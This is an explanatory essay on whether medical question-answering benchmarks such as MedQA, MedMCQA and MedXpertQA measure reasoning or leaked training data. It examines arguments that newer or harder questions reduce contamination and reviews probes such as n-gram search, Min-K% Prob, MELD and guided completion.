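# Do medical question-answering benchmarks measure reasoning or leaked training data?

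## Medical question sets and what a score on them can mean

A medical question-answering benchmark is a fixed set of questions with recorded answers that researchers use to compare language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Most of the questions come from exams that doctors take to get a licence or a training post. Each question has a stem, which is everything before the answer options, followed by one correct option and several wrong ones, called distractors. The answer key is the option recorded as correct, and a model's score is its accuracy, the share of questions on which it picks that option.

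The strongest models now beat the usual figure for human experts on the best-known of these sets. But many of the questions were on the public web before developers trained the models, so a high score could come from reasoning about a patient, from medical knowledge, or from having seen the question before. Some researchers therefore test on newer questions, including ones whose answer options are close in meaning. They expect models to have seen fewer of these, and they hope to see more clearly what a model gains from consulting outside sources. How well this works depends partly on what the sets contain and what a correct answer can be evidence of.

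### The question sets

Most comparisons start from MedQA. Jin, Pan and colleagues (*What Disease does this Patient Have?*, 2020) collected its questions from real licensing exams and mock tests that anyone could read online. The English part follows the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), and a "MedQA score" normally means accuracy on the 1,273 English questions in the test set. In a sample of 100 English questions, 98 described a patient and then asked for an answer such as a diagnosis, a treatment or a mechanism. To stay within fair use of the exam material, the team deleted one wrong option at random from each question, leaving four. A five-option version also circulates.

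MedMCQA is much larger than MedQA, and its questions are much shorter. They come from Indian entrance exams for postgraduate medical training and from mock tests for those exams (Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu, 2022). Question stems average about 13 words, compared with about 117 in MedQA, and typically ask for a single fact. The answers to the official test questions are not public, so researchers usually score models on the development set instead.

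PubMedQA is closer to a reading test. *PubMedQA* (Jin, Dhingra and colleagues, 2019) uses research articles whose titles are questions, such as whether statins before bypass surgery reduce a heart rhythm disorder afterwards. The model reads the abstract without its conclusion and answers yes, no or maybe. Studies of retrieval often remove the rest of the abstract too, so the model must find evidence itself. This variant is usually called *PubMedQA\** and is described in *SEMA-RAG* (2026).

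*Benchmarking Large Language Models on Answering and Explaining Challenging Medical Questions* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2024) added two harder question sets, MedBullets and JAMA Clinical Challenge. MedBullets is named after a study platform that posted links to exam-style questions on X, formerly Twitter. MedQA contains older questions from the same platform, but none of the ones in MedBullets. JAMA Clinical Challenge consists of real cases that a medical journal chose for their difficulty or unusual presentation, and its questions are more than twice as long as those in MedBullets.

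Zuo, Qu and colleagues (2025) drew the questions for *MedXpertQA* from medical licensing exams and from board exams in 17 specialties. They kept questions that had proved hard for people and models, and had models rewrite them and add distractors. The discussion below covers only the text questions, not the 2,000 test questions with images.

Unlike the sets above, MedDDx takes its questions and answers from STaRK-Prime, an existing collection about the entities in a biomedical database. In *KGARevion*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2024) added the three entities closest in meaning to each answer as distractors. The paper's worked example asks for a gene, and the four options are HSPA4, HSPA8, HSPA1B and HSPA1A. Semantic difficulty is this kind of difficulty, which comes from wrong options that are close in meaning to the correct one.

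| Question set | Year | Source | Size | Options | What it asks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedQA | 2019 | Abstracts of research articles | 1,000 with expert labels, 500 of them for testing | 3 (yes, no, maybe) | Whether a study's findings support a yes to its own question |
| MedQA (English) | 2020 | US licensing exams and mock tests | 12,723, of which 1,273 for testing | 4 or 5 | Diagnosis, treatment or mechanism for a patient |
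| MedMCQA | 2022 | Indian postgraduate entrance exams and mock tests | 193,155, of which 4,183 in the development set | 4 | Mostly single facts, across 21 subjects |
| MedBullets | 2024 | Study platform, April 2022 to December 2023 | 308 | 4 or 5 | Diagnosis or management of a simulated patient |
| JAMA Clinical Challenge | 2024 | Journal cases, July 2013 to October 2023 | 1,524 | 4 | Diagnosis or next step in a real case |
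| MedDDx | 2024 | STaRK-Prime | 1,769 | 4 | Which biomedical entity fits a description |
| MedXpertQA (text) | 2025 | Licensing and specialty board exams | 2,450 for testing | 10 | Diagnosis, treatment or basic medicine at specialist level |

The year given for each set is the year of the paper that introduced it, and the questions can be much older. MedMCQA includes questions from exams as far back as 1991. MedXpertQA appeared in 2025, but its source material was already public, so Zuo and colleagues had the questions rewritten.

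### Four routes to the same letter

Jin and colleagues print a sample MedQA question about a 57-year-old man with two months of weakness in his right arm and leg. The forearm has wasted and its reflexes are weak. The leg is stiff and shows a positive Babinski sign, an upward movement of the big toe that points to damage in the brain or spinal cord. Some of his relatives have had muscle or joint problems. Test-takers must choose which of five options is associated with the cause of his symptoms: either of two variants of immune-system genes (HLA-B8 or HLA-DR2), a mutation in the gene SOD1, a mutation in SMN1, or a viral infection. The answer key gives the SOD1 mutation.

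A model can work out the answer by reasoning. Wasting and weak reflexes suggest damage to the nerve cells that run to the muscles, while stiffness and the Babinski sign suggest damage to the cells higher up that control them. Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease of the motor nerves, damages both. The family history suggests the inherited form, which mutations in SOD1 can cause. Jin and colleagues present the question as an example of multi-step reasoning over three pieces of textbook evidence.

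The model may instead recall the deciding fact. If its training data described ALS in nearly the same terms as this stem and often mentioned SOD1 alongside, little reasoning is needed. Recall and reasoning are hard to separate here, because the chain of steps above also ends in a fact that reasoning could not supply. Cases differ in how much the answer depends on the earlier steps.

A model could also reach the answer by eliminating options. Even if it could not name any gene for ALS, it might connect the HLA variants with autoimmune disease, and SMN1 with spinal muscular atrophy, which usually begins in childhood and does not make limbs stiff. That would leave SOD1 and a vaguely described infection. Elimination like this takes some medical knowledge, but less than answering the same question without options.

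A model could also answer from memory of the question itself. MedQA has been on the web with its answers since 2020, and the exams and mock tests behind it have been there longer. A model trained on this question and its answer could give SOD1 after reading only the first sentence, and might still give it if someone changed the findings so that another option became correct.

The score treats all four alike. For *N* questions,

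accuracy = (1/*N*) × Σ 1[*aᵢ* = *kᵢ*]

where *aᵢ* is the option the model picks on question *i*, *kᵢ* is the keyed option, and the bracket is worth 1 if they match and 0 if they do not. The route appears nowhere in the formula. Luck counts as well: blind guessing earns 25% on four options and 10% on ten, and a model that answered "yes" every time would score about 55% on PubMedQA.

### Leakage, exposure and plain knowledge

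Leakage is the presence of test questions, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. Much of the literature calls this contamination. Exposure means that a particular model was trained on a particular question, whether or not this changed its answer. A model might have been trained on the SOD1 question but have been able to solve it anyway, in which case exposure did not affect its score.

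Fact exposure means that the model's training data included the medical fact that decides a question, say in a textbook chapter on inherited ALS, but not the question itself. This is ordinary knowledge, the same kind that a medical student gets from the chapter, and it does not count as leakage. Verbatim memorisation is a model's ability to reproduce the wording of a text from its training data. It is good evidence of exposure, but exposure can occur without it, since a model may retain a link between a stem and an answer without being able to recite either.

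A model's training cutoff is the date after which its training data contains little or nothing, so a question first written after that date should be new to the model. Developers seldom let outsiders inspect their training data, so researchers often have to infer from a model's behaviour whether it saw a question in training, using tests called leakage probes.

A model can do well on questions it has never seen and still do little reasoning, because it knows the facts. In *Can large language models reason about medical questions?*, Liévin, Hother and colleagues (2024) tried to separate reasoning from recall. A medical expert read 50 step-by-step answers to USMLE questions from InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from 2022, and marked reasoning, recall of knowledge and reading comprehension separately. Of the 34 answers that ended in a wrong option, 20 contained at least one correct reasoning step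 and 22 recalled some relevant knowledge correctly. Of the 16 that ended in the right option, four contained wrong or insufficient knowledge and two contained a wrong reasoning step. The study used one annotator and an old model, and the steps a model writes down may not be what produced its answer. Still, the quality of the written reasoning failed to match the correctness of the final answer often enough that one is a poor guide to the other.

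For *MedPAIR*, Hao, Alhamoud and colleagues (2025) asked 36 physician trainees which sentences in a case mattered for the answer, and compared their labels with estimates of which sentences mattered for several models' answers. The closest match was 65.9%, for a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. The estimates are rough, so some of the disagreement may be noise, but a correct answer does not guarantee that a model relied on the findings a doctor would use.

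The other omission is the answer options. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026), which appeared in November, provides the best recent evidence on them. It tested fourteen models on 3,076 questions: the MedQA test set, 1,000 questions from MedMCQA, 500 from PubMedQA and 303 from MedBullets. The main comparison uses twelve models, a smaller and a larger one from each of six developers (OpenAI, DeepSeek, Qwen, Meta, Mistral and Google). The other two are open-weight models, which anyone can download, and serve as a check on the effect of size.

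Each model was given three tasks. It first answered the questions in their ordinary multiple-choice form, then answered them in its own words without seeing the options. Finally, as a leakage probe, it saw only the options and had to reconstruct the question. The last two tasks exclude PubMedQA because its options are the same for every question, which leaves 2,576 questions. A separate model, Claude Sonnet 5, graded the free-text answers and the reconstructions.

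Without the answer options, mean accuracy across the twelve main models fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. Nananukul and Kejriwal conclude that a substantial part of a multiple-choice score reflects skill in using the options. That seems right, though the 31-point drop probably overstates this skill. A model that could answer 50.9% of the questions without options and guessed randomly among four options on the rest would score about 63%. Some questions also have several sensible answers until the options narrow them down, so a sensible free-text answer can be marked wrong because it differs from the answer key. Still, the gap is hard to explain by guessing alone, and all of it could arise even if the models had never seen the questions.

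Plain knowledge also matters because researchers try to add to it. Augmentation means giving a model outside knowledge when it answers. In text retrieval, a search system finds relevant passages and gives them to the model along with the question. A knowledge graph, the other common source, is a database of facts stored as triples of entity, relation and entity, such as *drug, treats, disease*. Either can raise accuracy only by correcting wrong answers, so the gain can't exceed the headroom, which is the share of questions the model gets wrong without help.

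### Where scores stand

Little of that headroom remains on MedQA. In 2020, Jin and colleagues' best system answered 36.7% of the English test questions correctly. OpenAI's Codex reached 60.2% in Liévin and colleagues' 2022 tests, just past the 60% pass mark, and GPT-4 reached 86.1% the following year. In Nananukul and Kejriwal's tests in September 2026, Qwen 3.7 Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna tied at 94.7%, each getting 68 of the 1,273 questions wrong. The table lists their results beside the earlier reference scores, in per cent.

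| Question set | Best of fourteen models, 2026 | GPT-4, 2023 | Human expert | Solved by all twelve main models | Missed by all twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 94.7 | 86.1 | 87.0 | 52 | 0.9 |
| MedMCQA | 83.8 | 73.7 | 90.0 | 40 | 4.8 |
| PubMedQA | 81.6 | 81.2 | 78.0 | 57 | 8.4 |
| MedBullets | 89.1 | – | – | 33 | 1.7 |

Across the four sets, all twelve main models solved the same 47% of the questions. Even the weakest, Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from July 2024, solved them, so those questions no longer distinguish between models. Every model missed another 107 questions. On 94 of these, at least eight models chose the same "wrong" option, which suggests the answer key may be wrong. Nananukul and Kejriwal had a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, audit the 107 keyed answers, and it judged 65 of them wrong, outdated, ambiguous or no better than another option. No clinician has confirmed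 those verdicts, but if even half are right, some of the apparent room for improvement is a gain that no model could achieve by knowing more. PubMedQA may be the clearest example, because its best score has hardly changed since 2023 and several of its unsolved questions depend on whether a qualified finding counts as "yes" or "maybe".

Vals AI, a company that tests language models, has archived its *MedQA* ranking, with a notice that performance has saturated and new models will not be added. In the last update, on 16 April 2026, OpenAI's o1 led with 96.52%, ahead of GPT 5.1 at 96.38% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 96.37%. o1 dates from 2024 and still ranks above its successors, which suggests that the top of the ranking now measures little. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4, the strongest public models of late 2026, appear neither in this ranking nor among the fourteen models in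 the Nananukul and Kejriwal study.

Different testers can report very different scores for the same model. Vals AI drew 2,000 questions at random from MedQA, more than the whole English test set contains, and also ran versions with racial stereotypes inserted. It lists Llama 4 Maverick at 43.3%, while Nananukul and Kejriwal measured 89.9%. A difference that large is unlikely to reflect the model's medical ability. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) reports that in early trials the grading program marked correct answers as wrong because the model had ignored the required format. Something similar may have happened here.

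*Medmarks* also gives the broadest view of which benchmarks models can still improve on. Warner and colleagues ran 61 models on 30 medical benchmarks and reported mean accuracies of 78.4% on MedQA, 65.6% on MedMCQA and about 24% on MedXpertQA, the lowest among the benchmarks that need no judge. These averages understate what the best models of late 2026 can do, because they include many small models and the newest models tested were from the generation of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. MedXpertQA questions also have ten options, so guessing would score 10%, compared with 25% on a four-option test.

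## Why newer and harder questions are thought to reduce leakage

When a question set has become too easy and may have leaked, researchers often switch to a newer or harder one. They tend to justify the switch in a sentence or two, which runs together several claims that could be true or false separately. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. A model cannot have trained on questions that appeared after its training cutoff.
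2. Developers are less likely to have collected hard questions for training, and models learn less from the hard questions that developers did collect.
3. When the options are close in meaning, surface cues stop working, so a correct answer requires the right knowledge.
4. A gain from augmentation on such questions is therefore real, because the model got the answer from the added source and not from memory.

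Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) give the fullest version of this argument in *MedKGent*. They built a knowledge graph from ten million PubMed abstracts and tested five models with and without it. One version of the paper describes the MedDDx benchmark as designed to reduce leakage and links the models' lower accuracy on it to a "reduced risk of training data leakage". It also reports that the graph raised accuracy by up to 8.6 points on the benchmark's hardest level.

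Su and colleagues said they created MedDDx because models struggle to pick the correct answer from similar options and because researchers often need to tell similar molecules apart. *MedLA* (2025), which presents a later system tested on MedDDx, repeats these two reasons, neither of which concerns leakage.

### Questions from after the cutoff

The premise about dates is nearly true by definition. Kim, Hwang and colleagues (2024) applied a weaker form of it in *Small Language Models Learn Enhanced Reasoning Skills from Medical Textbooks*, where they tested Meerkat, their family of medical models, on MedBullets. They described the MedBullets questions as "less likely to have been encountered during pre-training" and thought this also made them harder. Chen and colleagues, who compiled the set, call it "more challenging due to its recency".

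Su and colleagues made a stronger claim about AfriMed-QA, arguing that no model could have seen its questions because they came from health systems whose data are not online. The dataset (Olatunji, Nimo and colleagues, 2024) was released in November 2024 and contains 15,275 questions on African healthcare from more than 500 contributors in 16 countries. Su and colleagues used it to test whether KGARevion, their knowledge-graph system, depended on what its underlying model had learned from existing question sets. They chose it because it came out after all the models they were comparing.

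*LiveMedBench* (2026) continually adds clinical cases from online discussions to keep its questions new. The 38 models tested consistently did worse on cases from after their training cutoffs, and the paper presents this as proof that continual updating is necessary.

The premise holds only if questions are dated by when they were written. The MedBullets dates are those of the posts on X, and MedBullets may have written some of the questions earlier. The questions' absence from MedQA rules out only one earlier source. AfriMed-QA contributors could likewise have reused questions from published exams.

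The model also has to answer without searching the web. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) uses 6,803 questions from medical question sets released between 2020 and 2025 to examine systems that look things up while answering. Such a system might find a test question and its answer online, even if both were published after the model's training cutoff.

Questions that are new when published do not stay new. MedBullets ends in December 2023, and every model that Nananukul and Kejriwal tested came out later. For most current models, MedBullets is another public question set. *Infini-gram mini* (2025), which searched large collections of web text for benchmark questions, found that new benchmarks gradually turn up in recent collections. In one collection with a 2022 cutoff, it classed as contaminated 27.7% of the entries in MMLU, a general exam benchmark with some medical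 subjects.

The drop in scores on later cases in *LiveMedBench* does not by itself show that the earlier cases had leaked, because the later cases may be harder or may depend on medical findings that the model could not have known. Leakage also may not explain why models do better on the older MedQA than on MedBullets, since Chen and colleagues ran a leakage probe and found little sign of exposure on MedQA. A probe can miss exposure, though, so this result doesn't rule out leakage.

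### Questions that are hard

Zuo and colleagues give two reasons for thinking that hard questions leak less. MedXpertQA draws on difficult exams that "may have not yet been considered for training", and models may struggle to learn from complex questions even when developers train on them. They offered these reasons to explain the low leakage risk they had measured before rewriting the questions, but did not test either separately.

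Whether developers overlook hard questions depends on how they gather data. Some choose specific question sets, as Kim and colleagues did when they trained Meerkat on 9,308 MedQA questions and 182,821 MedMCQA questions, all from the training portions of those sets. A developer working this way might well leave out a specialist board exam. But a developer who collects web pages in bulk has no particular reason to skip a page because its medical content is difficult. The premise that developers overlook hard questions would be wrong if those questions appeared in training data as often as easy ones from equally public sources.

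The claim about learning confuses how hard a question is to solve with how hard its answer is to remember. The SOD1 question, for example, takes many steps to solve, but its answer is easy to remember. Researchers could test the claim by training a model on hard and easy questions the same number of times, then comparing how well it remembers the answers. Equal recall would count against the claim.

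How MedXpertQA was built suggests a better reason, though Zuo and colleagues do not make this argument. They filtered the questions with eight models, discarding any question that one of the weaker models answered correctly in all four attempts. A model that had memorised an answer would often get it right every time, so the filter probably removed some leaked questions along with the easy ones. However, it could only catch leaked questions that those models had memorised, and later models may have trained on the questions that remained.

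A recent result from Nananukul and Kejriwal's study does not fit the idea that newer or harder questions leak less. Every model scored lower on MedBullets, the newer set, than on MedQA. Yet the two best models reconstructed 29.4% and 28.1% of MedBullets questions from the options alone, slightly above their rates for all three sets combined. This is not proof of exposure, because models can sometimes infer a question from distinctive options, but it gives no sign that the models had less exposure to MedBullets.

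The explanations also become circular when researchers combine them. Kim and colleagues think the MedBullets questions are hard partly because models have not been trained on them, while Zuo and colleagues think models are less likely to have learned the MedXpertQA questions because they are hard. Zhang and colleagues associate low scores with low leakage, but low scores could equally come from obscure facts, more answer options or errors in the answer key. Researchers need some evidence of exposure other than accuracy to avoid this circularity.

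### Options that are close in meaning

The premise about similar options concerns a different shortcut. If a question asks for a gene and only one option is a gene, a model can answer it without knowing the biology. Even when all the options are genes, one may appear more often in texts about the disease in the question. Su and colleagues argue that models "rely heavily on semantic dependencies" of this sort.

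MedDDx has three levels, based on how much the wrong options vary in their similarity to the correct answer. It has 483 Basic, 1,041 Intermediate and 245 Expert questions, and the Expert level has the least variation. One Expert question asks which gene is active in the pericardium, the sac around the heart, but not in two regions of the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain. The options are ADH1A, ADH1B, ADH1C and ADH4, and the names alone are little help in choosing among them.

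*Enhancing Clinical Multiple-Choice Questions Benchmarks with Knowledge Graph Guided Distractor Generation* (2025) used a knowledge graph to generate more difficult distractors for existing questions. DeepSeek V3's average accuracy fell from 67.0% to 56.9%, and the paper calls the new questions a more rigorous evaluation. The lower accuracy does not show that they test medical knowledge better, because a distractor that is too close to the answer may be partly correct.

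The premise holds only if the distractors are similar to the answer but clearly wrong, and no other cue gives the answer away. If models scored well above chance after seeing only the options, there must be such a cue. It would also count against the premise if the harder levels were not harder for models, and Zhang and colleagues report that several of their models did better on MedDDx-Expert than on MedDDx-Basic. They suggest that the Expert distractors may be more consistent with one another in a way that suits the models. A simpler possibility is that similarity between options is a poor measure of what models find difficult.

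Even if the premise is true, similar distractors do little about leakage. They make elimination harder, but a model that remembers the answer can choose it without eliminating the others. The MedDDx questions and answers were already public in STaRK-Prime, which *STaRK* (2024) introduced in April. A model trained on those pairs could recognise the correct gene whatever distractors Su and colleagues placed beside it.

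### A gain from added knowledge

The premise about augmentation depends on the other three. If a question was not in a model's training data and the model cannot guess the answer from the options, then any improvement after retrieval seems to come from the retrieved knowledge. Zhang and colleagues interpret their gains on MedDDx as evidence that structured medical knowledge is valuable, and Su and colleagues treat KGARevion's gain on AfriMed-QA as evidence that it works on unseen questions.

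This also requires the added source to be independent of the test. A search system that returns a copy of the question with its answer has leaked the question, even if the model never trained on it. A related problem arises with KGARevion, which checks facts against PrimeKG, the biomedical knowledge graph that also supplies STaRK-Prime's facts. Some of KGARevion's gain on MedDDx may therefore come from access to the data behind the answer key. AfriMed-QA is a better test in this respect because its questions come from clinical contributors, not a biological database.

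The premise would be weaker if the gain disappeared once researchers removed copies of the questions from the source. It would also be weaker if irrelevant text or extra attempts at the question helped just as much, because then the added knowledge would not explain the gain.

However, a gain can be real even if some of the questions have leaked. If a model has already memorized half the answers, a useful source can still help it with the rest. Leakage of this kind leaves less room for improvement, so it is more likely to hide a gain than to create one.

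### New date, new wording, new facts

Much of the disagreement comes from using "new" to mean three different things. A question is new in date if it first appeared after the model's training cutoff. It is new in wording if the training data contain no close copy of its text. It is new in facts if its answer depends on a medical fact that became available only after the cutoff.

A recent exam can still contain old wording, since examiners can reuse questions. Lightly rewriting those questions is not enough to prevent leakage either. *FictionalQA* (2025) notes in its review of earlier work that even a fairly small amount of training on rephrased test questions can inflate scores.

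Newly collected questions may still test old knowledge, as Wu, Pan and colleagues (2024) point out in *AntiLeakBench*. They instead generate questions automatically from real-world facts that changed after a model's knowledge cutoff, and they consider only this approach strictly free of contamination.

That standard is stricter than avoiding leakage, because it also excludes fact exposure. It would be an odd requirement for a medical exam, since doctors are supposed to answer from established knowledge. It makes more sense for a test of augmentation, where the researcher wants to know that the model lacked the fact before consulting the source. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) takes an intermediate position. It warns that memorised partial answers and closely related information can undermine a test when it matters how the model reaches the answer, and advises researchers to check whether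 a benchmark's source material was in common training data.

| Question set | New date? | New wording? | New facts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedBullets | Only for models with early enough cutoffs, and if the questions are as recent as the posts | Likely for those models | Not required |
| AfriMed-QA | For models with cutoffs before November 2024 | Yes for those models, if contributors wrote their own questions | Not required |
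| MedXpertQA | No, the source questions were already public | Partly, through rewriting and added distractors | Not required |
| MedDDx | For models with cutoffs before April 2024 | Yes for those models | No, the facts come from public databases |
| AntiLeakBench (not medical) | Yes, for the model whose cutoff it uses | Yes | Yes |

A question can be newly worded without containing new information, as MedDDx shows. *STaRK* describes an automated process that turns existing database entries into questions resembling those a person might ask. *From Guidelines to Guarantees* (2025) similarly generates questions from existing clinical guidelines, and claims that they resist contamination in a way that fixed exam sets do not.

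A Basic question in MedDDx asks for a drug that treats peptic ulcers and also suppresses *Helicobacter pylori*, a stomach bacterium. The options are rebamipide, ecabet, bendazac and nepafenac. Training data collected before 2024 is unlikely to include that question, but it could include research articles about all four drugs. A model's correct answer would then reflect exposure to the facts, not leakage of the question. A wrong answer wouldn't show whether the question had leaked, because the model may never have learned the fact, or may have been trained on the question without retaining the answer.

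## How to test whether a model has seen the questions

Since few developers publish their training data, most evidence of exposure comes from leakage probes. Six kinds are in common use.

| Probe | Access it needs | What a positive result shows |
|---|---|---|
| N-gram overlap | The training data, or a stand-in for it | The question's wording is in that collection of text |
| Perplexity and Min-K% Prob | The probability the model gives to each piece of the question's text | The wording is unusually predictable for the model |
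| MELD | The model's text output | The model can continue the question almost word for word |
| Guided completion | Text output, and a dataset with a known name | The model can do this when the prompt names the dataset |
| TS-Guessing | Text output | The model can supply a wrong option missing from the prompt |
| Paraphrase quiz | Text output, and another model to write paraphrases | The model picks out the original wording more often than chance |

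### Searching for the text

The most direct test is to search the training data for the question. Web pages often copy a question with small changes, so researchers compare n-grams, or runs of *n* consecutive words, and count a question as found if enough of its n-grams appear in the data. Small changes are more likely to hide a short question than a long one. With *n* = 8, an average MedQA stem of 117 words yields 110 n-grams, so some can still match when others don't. An average MedMCQA stem of 13 words yields only six, and changing a single word in the middle breaks all of them.

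The result also depends on which text the researcher searches. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024) compared 13 benchmarks with two collections of text, the corpus behind Meta's first Llama models and a public one called the Pile. The Llama corpus contained substantially more of every benchmark except one. For three sets of maths and coding problems, the Llama corpus had substantial contamination, while the Pile had none that affected scores.

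When no corpus is available, researchers can search the web instead. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) used Bing and Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and found between 1% and 47% of the test questions in six multiple-choice benchmarks. Search engines limit query length, which rules out searching for long passages, and they cannot find material that a developer bought or commissioned privately.

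The share of questions flagged also depends on the threshold. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) searched the web for 513 MMLU questions and flagged a question if the top five results contained both the correct answer and more than 30% of the question's 8-grams. 13.8% of the questions met this threshold, but 40.7% had at least some overlap.

A match shows that the wording is in the collection, but not that the model retained it, or even that the answer was there. Any corpus that includes PubMed will match PubMedQA's titles and abstracts almost completely, whether or not it includes the question set. N-gram searches also miss translations and thorough paraphrases.

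### Measuring how predictable the text is

A language model works through text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. Text from the training data tends to get higher probabilities than comparable new text. Perplexity summarises this for a text of *T* tokens:

perplexity = exp(−(1/*T*) × Σ log *p*(*xₜ* | *x*₁ … *xₜ₋₁*))

A low value means that the model predicted the text easily, but a model can also do this with plenty of text it has never seen. Exam stems open with stock phrases about a patient's age and complaint, so a model trained on thousands of them will predict a new one well.

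*The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (2025) describes a test called Min-K% Prob, which takes the K% of tokens to which the model assigned the lowest probabilities, averages their log-probabilities, and ignores the rest. An unseen question should contain a few tokens that the model predicts poorly, such as an odd laboratory value or an unexpected occupation. If the model predicts even those fairly well, it may have seen the text before.

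Both measures need the model's probabilities for the question's own tokens, which open-weight models provide but many commercial services do not. Even with full access, the result for a single question is unreliable. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, note that many texts are easy to predict for a model that never trained on them, and that the signal for any one text fades as models get larger. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) adds that flawed evaluations have complicated progress on such tests, and cites an argument that membership in the training data can be "blurry". A model may have trained on half a question, or on a version with the same findings but a different patient age.

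An alternative is to test the whole set at once, using the order of its questions. A model trained on the published file may assign the questions a higher probability in their published order than after shuffling. The questions' difficulty doesn't affect the comparison, because the text is the same both times. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (2023) applied this test to five open models and eight benchmarks, and found no pervasive verbatim contamination. It also tested models that could not have seen the benchmarks, including BioMedLM, which its developers trained only on PubMed. For MMLU, the test wrongly flagged one of these models on 14 of the benchmark's files, and the researchers excluded those files. Exam questions may also have reached a model one at a time from study websites, in no particular order, and this method would not detect that.

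Zuo and colleagues used perplexity differently, to check whether rewriting the MedXpertQA questions had reduced the risk of leakage. They gave GPT-4o each question followed by a cue such as "Answer:" and measured the perplexity of the model's *output*. They also used edit similarity and ROUGE-L, a measure of shared word sequences, to compare that output with the explanation published with the original question.

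| Measure (GPT-4o) | Before rewriting | After rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of the output | 1.03 × 10²¹⁸ | 1.35 × 10²⁴⁷ |
| ROUGE-L against the explanation | 0.189 | 0.166 |
| Edit similarity to the explanation | 0.269 | 0.242 |

All three changed as hoped, and Zuo and colleagues conclude that the risk was already low and fell further. But the perplexities look too high. A model that spread its probability evenly over 200,000 possible tokens would have a perplexity of 200,000, so values near 10²¹⁸ suggest that the calculation did not average over the length of the output. If so, longer answers alone could have produced the rise in perplexity.

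The overlap scores are easier to interpret, but they measure memory of the explanations, and GPT-4o could have seen a question many times without its explanation. Rewording any question, seen or unseen, would probably also cause a small drop, because models usually answer somewhat differently when the prompt changes. The analysis shows no sign of heavy memorisation by GPT-4o, gives only weak evidence that the rewriting helped, and covers no other model.

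### Asking the model to continue the question

Researchers who can only read a model's output can test whether it recites. The best-known method in medicine is MELD, the "memorization effects Levenshtein detector", from Nori, King and colleagues (2023), in *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems*. GPT-4 had done very well on licensing exam questions, and they wanted to know whether it had memorised them. MELD works as follows:

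1. Split the question into two halves.
2. Give the model the first half and have it generate as many tokens as the second half contains, with random variation turned off.
3. Count the Levenshtein distance between the output and the real second half. This is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other.
4. Divide by the length of the longer text and subtract the result from 1.

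A score of at least 0.95 counts as a near-exact match. Take this invented question, which is 100 characters long:

*A baker of 34 has wheezed at work for two months. He is well at weekends. Which test should be next?*

The model sees the first sentence, and the remaining 50 characters stay hidden. Suppose it continues, "He is okay at weekends. Which test should be next?" Changing *okay* to *well* takes four substitutions, so

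similarity = 1 − 4/50 = 0.92

This misses the 0.95 threshold, which allows only two wrong characters at this length, although few people would doubt that the model had seen the question. A model that had never seen it might write, "He has never smoked. What is the likely diagnosis?" That would still score at least 0.30, because any two English sentences share some letters and spaces in the same order. Unrelated text therefore scores roughly 0.2 to 0.3, so a score in that range shouldn't be read as slight memorisation.

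Nori and colleagues found that GPT-4 could regenerate questions from SQuAD 2.0, a popular reading-comprehension dataset, with 99% overlap 17% of the time. On two official sets of USMLE practice questions, it never reached 50% overlap. They described their detection method, MELD, as having "high precision but unknown recall", meaning that a match is probably a real case of memorisation, but nobody knows how many cases the method misses. The SQuAD result suggests it can miss many, because GPT-4 had evidently seen that dataset and still failed to reproduce most of the questions with 99% overlap.

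They also thought exposure unlikely because the exam materials were behind a paywall. The self-assessments, which they had bought, were paywalled, but the sample exam was a set of files on the USMLE's website. The paper reports no MELD result for MedQA. In a follow-up later that year, *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (2023), the team repeated that such tests cannot guarantee that a model has not seen the data.

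The largest recent use of MELD on medical questions is in *MedicalAgentsBench for complex medical reasoning* (Shao, Tang and colleagues, 2026). The paper builds a benchmark of 862 difficult questions from eight existing sets, including MedQA, MedBullets and MedXpertQA, and applies MELD to both the full sets and the harder selection. OpenAI's models had median similarities of 20% to 25%. The open-weight models DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B and Llama 3.3 70B had much higher medians. Some of the open-weight models reproduced question texts from MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, at over 95% character accuracy.

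The 95% matches are good evidence of exposure, at least where the text is long and specific. Shao and colleagues manually checked high scores on MedMCQA and MedExQA, another medical question set, and attributed some of them to standard medical terminology. Short question stems full of stock phrases can produce a high score without any leakage.

The OpenAI models' low scores are weaker evidence. They are about the same as unrelated text would get, as expected if a model never saw the questions. But a model could also score this low if it saw the questions without storing their wording, or if its developer trained it to answer users rather than recite documents. Given half a patient case, a model trained that way may start discussing the diagnosis. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that the absence of a match does not guarantee clean data, but they then base their main comparisons on OpenAI models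 because these have the "lowest contamination risk". Their test showed only that these models had the lowest rate of verbatim recitation.

The harder selection scored lower than the full sets for every model, partly because of how it was made. The preprint *Medical Agents Bench for Complex Medical Reasoning* (2025) reports using MELD to filter out questions that models might have memorised, and similarity of 20% to 40% on the remaining ones. Low scores after such a filter do not show that hard questions leak less.

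Guided completion gives the model more help by naming the source of the text. In *Time Travel in LLMs* (2023), testers give the model the name of the dataset, the split (such as the test set) and the first part of an entry. They then ask it to complete the entry exactly as it appears in the dataset. A second prompt is the same but omits the dataset's name. If including the name brings the output closer to the original, the model has probably linked that text to that dataset. *Time Travel in LLMs* also tried the method on a copy of GPT-3.5 trained on test data and confirmed that it detected the contamination. Most probes of medical benchmarks lack such a check. Nananukul and Kejriwal ran guided completion as a control alongside their reconstruction task.

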